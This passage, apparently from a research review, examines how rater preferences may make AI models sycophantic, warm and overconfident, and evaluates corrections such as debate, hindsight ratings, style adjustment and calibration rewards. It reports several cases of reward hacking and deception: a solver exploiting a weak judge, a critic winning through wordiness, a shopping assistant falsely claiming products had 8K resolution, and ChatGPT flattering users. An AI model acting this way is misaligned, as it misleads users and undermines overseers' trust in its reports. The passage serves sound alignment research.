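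GPT-6.2 Astra may be an example of a model shaped more by graders than by users. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as highly intelligent but poor at working out what the user wants, and as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Most feedback on the model was negative, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at its release that the company had more work to do to make its models nice to work with. Yet it guesses the most of the models in the table that took the revised test. If models guessed mainly out of an urge to please people, we would expect a frequent guesser to be better liked.

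That is weak evidence because it rests on one commentator's reading of public reactions. A model could also please raters in short exchanges and still annoy people in long projects. A proper test would train two copies of the same model, one on raters' comparisons and one on automatically checked answers. If rater bias affects training, the first copy should become warmer and more agreeable, and sound more confident even on questions without a right answer. The second copy should guess more if the checker gives no credit for admitting ignorance, but its warmth should change little.

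### Character by design

Developers choose some traits deliberately. OpenAI says that it designed ChatGPT's default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values, and the April update was partly an attempt to improve that personality. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", Anthropic aims for a "warm relationship" with users, and companies such as Replika design their chatbots for friendship and romance. An assistant may therefore be warm because its designers intended it to be, even if raters would have been content with a cooler one.

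Deliberate design could also explain why models differ. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 18 models and found that they were becoming alike in core reasoning but not in interactive traits such as sycophancy. If every laboratory's raters had the same tastes, and those tastes determined how models behave, we might expect interactive traits to converge too. But laboratories hire different raters and give them different instructions, so variation alone doesn't show that a trait was deliberate.

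A developer's published intentions can sometimes show that a behavior was unintended. The Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, so the sycophancy of April 2025 was evidently an accident. Warmth is harder to classify, because developers ask for it and some raters probably like it. A developer could separate these two influences by changing its description of the desired character, keeping the same ratings, and measuring how much the model's manner changed.

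A model's manner can change without any training. OpenAI's first response to the sycophancy was to edit the system prompt. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed three of their models to be warm instead of training them to be, accuracy often fell too, though by less and not as consistently. Someone who studies ChatGPT through its ordinary interface may therefore be measuring the effects of its system prompt.

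### How far outsiders can trace a trait

Outsiders can describe a released model's behaviour in detail, but they can seldom identify its cause. Raters' tastes, exam-style scoring and automatic checkers could all make a model guess, and warmth could come from web text, raters or the designers' brief. Ibrahim and colleagues note that companies' training methods after pretraining vary and remain opaque. Laboratories rarely publish their raters' comparisons, their reward models or the weights they give to different rewards.

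The best evidence comes from comparing a model before and after a stage of training. If the developer releases both copies, anyone can test them for sycophancy or overconfidence. Otherwise, outsiders can compare successive versions of a product, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with GPT-4o, but many things may have changed between versions. A public reward model that favours confident answers isn't conclusive either, because the developer may not use it, and Lamparth and colleagues found that training on such a model doesn't always make answers more confident.

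Sometimes no single stage is responsible. If OpenAI's account is right, the thumbs signal did harm because other changes had also weakened the signal that restrained it. If the signals had been weighted differently, the thumbs signal might have done no harm. To find such a combination, a developer has to retrain the model repeatedly, leaving out one change each time. This is expensive, and outsiders can't do it.

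In one case, preference training probably made a released model too agreeable, though the evidence is largely the developer's own account. In April 2025, users could see within days that ChatGPT had started flattering them, but without OpenAI's explanation they couldn't have known whether the cause was a new reward, a new system prompt or a decision to make it friendlier. The link to preference training is weaker for warmth, which developers openly aim for. It is weakest for guessing, because rates differ more than tenfold between models and the way laboratories score answers explains the behaviour at least as well as raters' preferences do.

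## Which corrections have been proposed, and how well do they work?

Developers can try to correct a bias towards charisma by helping raters check answers, collecting ratings later, adjusting the reward, or replacing raters with an automatic check. Most of these methods have had some success in experiments, though usually on questions with known answers.

### Source access, quotations and debate

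The simplest correction is to give raters the source text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people hard questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. People who had neither the story nor any other help were right 60% of the time. In earlier research, people who could read the stories got 89% of such questions right. But the stories are about 5,000 words long, and few raters will read that much to judge one answer.

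Khan and colleagues therefore tested whether models that had read the story could help judges who hadn't. In each debate, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. A program marked quotations that appeared in the story as verified, and the researchers told judges to trust only these. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, nearly as often as people who had read the whole story.

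Verifying quotations stops a model from inventing them, but the model can still choose a misleading one. An opponent can then supply the omitted passage. When a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, judges were right 78% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which many of the judges' mistakes arose because a single adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

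Khan and colleagues also selected the most persuasive of several possible arguments, much as preference training selects for approval. This selection made model judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser, but more accurate when they heard a debate. Persuasive skill helped both sides of a debate but helped the side with the right answer more.

Two later studies tested debate on topics where judges may start with mistaken beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological developments and chose judges so that about half began with a false belief. The table shows how often human judges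 were right before and after getting help.

| Study | Subject | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Stories the judges couldn't read | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known science and technology | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate helped in all three studies, but less when there was no story that could settle the question. In the study by Carro and colleagues, judges choosing between two statements did only about eight percentage points better than guessing, even after a debate. Accuracy on related questions that the debate hadn't covered rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that increase could easily be due to chance. A weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

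The single adviser is also an unfair stand-in for an ordinary assistant, which isn't told to defend a wrong answer half the time. In the COVID-19 study, when judges began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% still gave the right answer at the end. Debate's advantage over one adviser was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, and the 4.7 points were too few to rule out chance.

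Debate works only if the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that true and false claims were equally persuasive when the listener had little confidence, which is when people are most likely to ask for help. Truth also had a smaller advantage when models argued than when people did. Each conversation had only one persuader, and an opponent might restore some of the advantage. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that better debaters will always favour the truth.

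### Debate as a source of rewards

Debate must improve the reward as well as one person's decision if it is to correct preference training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a weaker model judged a stronger model's answers to programming problems and logic puzzles, with or without a critic. In three of the five model pairings, the critic improved the judge's labels by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

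The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked its objections. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Stopping after one critique saves computation, and a developer could also use the method with human raters. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems.

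In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate during training. One model solved mathematics problems, a copy of it criticised the solutions, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes it won, and the critic received the rest. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure progress.

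Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% against 72.6%, while training on the answer key reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

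In early runs, however, the judge favoured wordy arguments, so the critic's objections grew longer until it won on almost every problem. A critic can therefore bring back the reward for charisma that it was meant to correct. Kenton and colleagues fixed the problem by limiting critiques to 150 words, though this sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real error.

### Expert raters and separate scores

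Another option is to choose better raters. Hosking and colleagues found many factual errors that crowdworkers had missed in authoritative-sounding answers, but the researchers also had more time and an interest in the result, so the difference doesn't reflect expertise alone. Wen and colleagues' judges were skilled with texts but still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers in the time they had.

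Having experts rate even a minority of answers can offset crowdworkers' preference for confidence. Suppose that crowdworkers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one 60% of the time, while experts prefer it only 10% of the time. If experts rate one pair in five, the combined preference is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%, so the ratings don't train the reward model to favour the wrong answer. These numbers are invented, and real experts may be less reliable. Experts are also expensive. Another problem is that developers usually collect human ratings before training starts, and as the model changes, those ratings may no longer cover the kinds of answer it gives.

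Developers can also ask raters to score accuracy and style separately, then decide how much each should count, which a single overall preference doesn't allow. For example, a developer who wants tone to break ties between equally accurate answers can give style a small weight.

Asking raters about accuracy and style separately doesn't guarantee that style won't affect their accuracy scores. The crowdworkers who missed errors in authoritative answers were looking for errors, so their liking for the tone probably affected how they scored accuracy. Asking different people about accuracy and style wouldn't solve this if the people judging accuracy still read the original tone. It might work better to show them each answer rewritten in the same plain style, provided that the rewriting preserves the facts. None of these experiments tested this.

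### Rating advice after seeing the result

Collecting ratings later lets people judge an assistant on its record instead of its promises, as voters can with an incumbent. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings given after the shopper had learned how the purchase turned out. They call this hindsight simulation because a language model simulates the outcome, so no real purchase is needed.

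In the main setting, a simulated shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks an assistant about three products. Only the assistant can see the full list of features. The shopper then buys one or none. In ordinary training, another model playing the user compares two such conversations at this point. In the hindsight version, that model is first told whether the product met the requirement.

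When an assistant was trained on immediate ratings, simulated users' satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell. In one example, this assistant falsely claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, while the assistant trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one of the two assistants and scored the results. A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A purchase that met the requirement scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

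| Result for human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The assistants received almost identical immediate ratings, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no basis for choosing between them. On average, shoppers who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings would have been better off buying nothing.

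The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed. An assistant that exaggerates a television's resolution may raise the shopper's hopes, but the simulated outcome is still based on the resolution in the product list. In terms of the pandering models, hindsight raises the chance that voters learn the result before they vote.

The simulation can still be wrong. If it treats a harmful diet as safe, an assistant will earn good ratings for recommending it. Shopping advice is also easy to judge, because the product either has the feature or lacks it. Advice on changing careers may take years to prove good or bad, and much depends on what the person does next. People in the study who bought nothing learned nothing more, so their later ratings couldn't reflect that the assistant had put them off a suitable product.

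All the training feedback came from a language model playing the shopper. The human experiment shows that people did better with the resulting assistant, but it doesn't show that training on real people's delayed ratings would work as well. Real users might not return to leave a rating.

### Adjusting for length and style

If raters like long answers and lists, a developer can estimate how much these features affect their choices and subtract the effect. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by its users' votes, adjusts its leaderboard in this way. The method adds measures of style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

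$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma_1 d_{\text{length}} + \gamma_2 d_{\text{lists}} + \gamma_3 d_{\text{headings}}$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, and each $d$ is the difference between their answers in one style feature. The regression estimates the strengths and the style effects $\gamma$ together from all the votes. It can separate strength from style because voters compare the same two models many times, and the longer answer doesn't always come from the same model. The leaderboard then ranks models by $\theta$ alone.

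Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a log-odds advantage of 0.41, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer. If votes between other models show that this much extra length adds 0.25 to the log-odds of winning, A's adjusted advantage is 0.16. A would then win about 54% of comparisons between answers of equal length.

A developer can correct a reward model similarly, by subtracting $\gamma_1$ times the length from each score. But the regression can't separate the effect of padding from that of useful detail. If raters favour longer answers only because they contain more good suggestions, the correction will penalise the model for including them.

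Over-correction may explain why some newer reward models in *One Bias After Another* penalised long answers, even correct ones. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, training exploited another feature instead. Controlling more features would help only if the developer could list every feature that training might exploit. Confidence and flattery are also harder to measure than the number of words or headings.

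### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that aims only to stop preference training from increasing sycophancy. Among the policies that agree with users' false beliefs no more often than the base policy does, they choose the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary preference training would produce.

The solution is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

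$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda A, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

$A$ is 1 if the answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. As in the covariance theorem, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights $e^{\beta r}$ of the base model's agreeing and correcting answers. Subtracting $\lambda$ multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, which reduces the average from $m_1$ to $m_0$. The two groups then have the same average weight, so each keeps the share it had before training.

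The penalty doesn't change the relative likelihood of responses within each group. If training without it would make a clear correction three times as likely as a muddled one, training with it does too. The change is therefore minimal, and a developer might prefer it to discarding every comparison in which a rater favoured agreement.

If every agreeing answer scores 0.4 above every correction, the right penalty $\lambda$ is 0.4. When scores vary, it depends on the optimisation pressure $\beta$. In an earlier example, agreeing answers all scored 1, while 5% of corrections scored 5 and the rest scored 0. The penalty should then be about 0.68 at $\beta = 0.1$, but zero at $\beta = 1$ because the few excellent corrections already make agreement less common.

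Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, set so that average agreement doesn't rise. This penalty will be too large for some prompts and too small for others.

The correction needs a detector that recognises both stated and implied agreement. If the detector misses implied agreement, training will favour it. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, or the penalty will discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. Because the target is the base policy's own rate of agreement, the correction leaves in place any sycophancy the model learned from web text.

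Shapira and colleagues didn't test their correction. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-$N$ selection. That supports the general idea of penalizing agreement, but it doesn't show whether the minimal penalty preserves more of a model's usefulness than a cruder one.

### Reward models that take account of stated confidence

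To make a model's confidence informative, training should reward high confidence when the answer is good and penalize it when the answer is bad, not just stop rewarding models for sounding sure. Leng, Huang and colleagues (*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, 2024) tried to build these incentives into reward models without an answer key.

Researchers first added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer. When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even if raters had rejected the answer. The researchers then trained a reward model on answers with added confidence scores to prefer high confidence on answers raters had chosen and low confidence on those they had rejected.

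Their other method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. If it scores one point below average, stating 90% subtracts 0.8 points and stating 10% adds 0.8.

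The researchers measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On one set of common-sense questions, a Llama model had an average gap of 17 percentage points after ordinary preference training, 12 with the retrained reward model and 5 with the adjusted reward. Its accuracy was 76–77% in all three cases. Scores on general tests of conversation and problem-solving fell little or not at all.

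The correction was much less effective on harder questions. When the same model had to answer school mathematics problems without working through them, it got only about 11% right. The correction reduced the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 88 points to 80, so the model was still very overconfident.

Both methods also inherit the raters' mistakes, because they treat a preferred or high-scoring answer as a good one. If raters chose a false answer for its polish, the correction teaches the model to state that answer with high confidence. The methods remove the direct reward for stating a high confidence number, but they can't make that number more accurate than the raters' judgments.

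### Rewards for honest confidence

Where the right answer is known, a developer can reward calibration directly. Let $q$ be the model's stated confidence, and let $y$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model receives

$$1 - (q - y)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have used since 1950. A model that is right 60% of the time and says so earns $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$ when it is right and $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$ when it is wrong, or 0.76 on average. If it claims 95%, it earns almost 1 when it is right but only about 0.10 when it is wrong, and its average drops to about 0.64. In general, a model with a probability $p$ of being right expects

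$$1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the model's stated probability $q$, and it is zero when $q = p$, so the best policy is to state the true probability.

The penalty must square the gap between $q$ and $y$. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests penalizing the plain gap instead, with $q$ as the probability the model gives its chosen option. A model that is right 60% of the time would then have an average penalty of 0.48 at a confidence of 60%, but only 0.40 at 100%. It would minimize its penalty by being completely certain whenever its chance of being right was above 50%.

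The Brier score has a loophole of its own. A model can give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence and collect the full point. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by rewarding correctness as well:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

When a model honestly states the probability $p$ that its answer is right, its expected reward is now $p^2$. That is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and zero for one with no chance. The model maximizes its expected reward by choosing its most probable answer and stating that answer's probability.

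If calibration counts for too much relative to correctness, a model can earn more reward by answering wrongly on purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a version of the reward that gives correctness a weight of $\alpha$ and calibration $1 - \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a model whose best answer has a 40% chance of being right earns an expected reward of 0.65 for giving that answer with 40% confidence, but 0.70 for a deliberate mistake with 0% confidence. Equal weights, which Damani and colleagues use, remove this incentive.

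Users differ in how confident a model must be before they act on its answer. A cautious user might require 95%, while someone playing a quiz might accept 20%. Suppose a user with threshold $t$ gains $1 - t$ by acting on a right answer and loses $t$ by acting on a wrong one. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proves that the combined reward equals twice the average result over all thresholds between 0 and 1, so training on it prepares a model for users with very different tolerance for error.

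Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table gives the model's accuracy and calibration error on this task and six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
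|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the trained task, the combined reward almost eliminated overconfidence and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Asking the model trained only on correctness to think about its uncertainty reduced the error in its confidence only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. When the model trained with the combined reward was given unfamiliar tasks, its stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. It also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

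*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies a further limit, similar to the one on preference training. A model learns only from the confidence levels it produces during training, so if it says "95%" almost every time, it rarely learns that "60%" would have earned a higher reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) tries to provide more training signal by also using the confidence a model states while it reasons.

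An answer can sound certain even when it comes with a calibrated number. Damani and colleagues' model states its confidence in a separate field, so it could write an assured paragraph and then add "60%". If people skip the number, they will still rely on the answer too much. But preference training may be less likely to remove numbers than to remove vague hedges, if raters are as tolerant of probabilities as Gaertig and Simmons' participants were.

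### Automatic checks in place of raters

The most direct way to avoid rewarding charisma is to replace raters with a program that checks whether answers are correct. The program can compare an answer to a mathematics problem with a key, or run code against tests. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, training on correctness alone raised accuracy from 40% to 63%. In Kenton and colleagues' study, an answer key did better than a model judge, with or without a critic.

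A checker that scores only the final answer doesn't reward warmth or polish. It doesn't discourage confident mistakes either, because a wrong answer earns nothing whether the model states it firmly or tentatively. That helps explain why training on correctness alone made calibration worse on unfamiliar tasks, even though accuracy there hardly changed. Adding the Brier score to the reward corrects some of this and needs no information beyond the answer key.

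Many tasks people give assistants have no answer key. Kenton and colleagues mention summaries of long documents, open-ended research and choices between competing values, and Elasky and colleagues mention creative writing and designing experiments. A reply to someone deciding whether to leave a job can be good in many ways, and its quality depends on facts about that person's life. For these tasks, developers still rely largely on ratings from people or models.

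When a reply recommends a plan, a developer can check details such as a date, a calculation or a quotation, but raters still have to judge the plan itself, and the way it is presented can influence them. Automatic checks therefore remove the raters' bias only where answers are easiest to verify, not where voters and raters seem most inclined to judge by appearance.

### Useful cues and biased judges

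Many of these corrections work less well because a confident tone can be a sign that an answer is right. Raters who don't know the subject would lose a useful clue if a developer removed the tone from both answers before showing them. But if the tone is left in, rewarding the raters' choices could make it a less reliable clue.

One possible correction is to have raters or checkers judge accuracy from plain versions of the answers, then use a scoring rule to reward the model for stating a confidence that matches the result. Readers would still see expressions of confidence, but the model would have no incentive to exaggerate them. This works only where someone can eventually establish the right answer, so it would help more with medical facts than with advice about a friendship.

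Developers may also want to replace biased human raters with a model. Strong model judges agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, according to earlier work cited by Elasky and colleagues, but they also tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own writing. A judge trained on human ratings may also have learned the raters' weaknesses. Khan and colleagues addressed position bias by showing the model judge each debate twice, with the order reversed, and addressed wordiness by limiting length. There is no equally simple fix for a judge that favours a confident tone.

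Model judges sometimes do as well as people, or better. In the COVID-19 study, models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Models without an assigned character did about as well as people, at 69.8%. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be chance.

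A judge's average accuracy can also be misleading, because training pushes the other model toward answers the judge gets wrong. Before using a model as a judge, a developer could test it on pairs of answers, one plain and correct, the other polished and wrong. The developer would need to repeat the test during training, since the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment became less reliable as the solver learned which answers the judge would accept.
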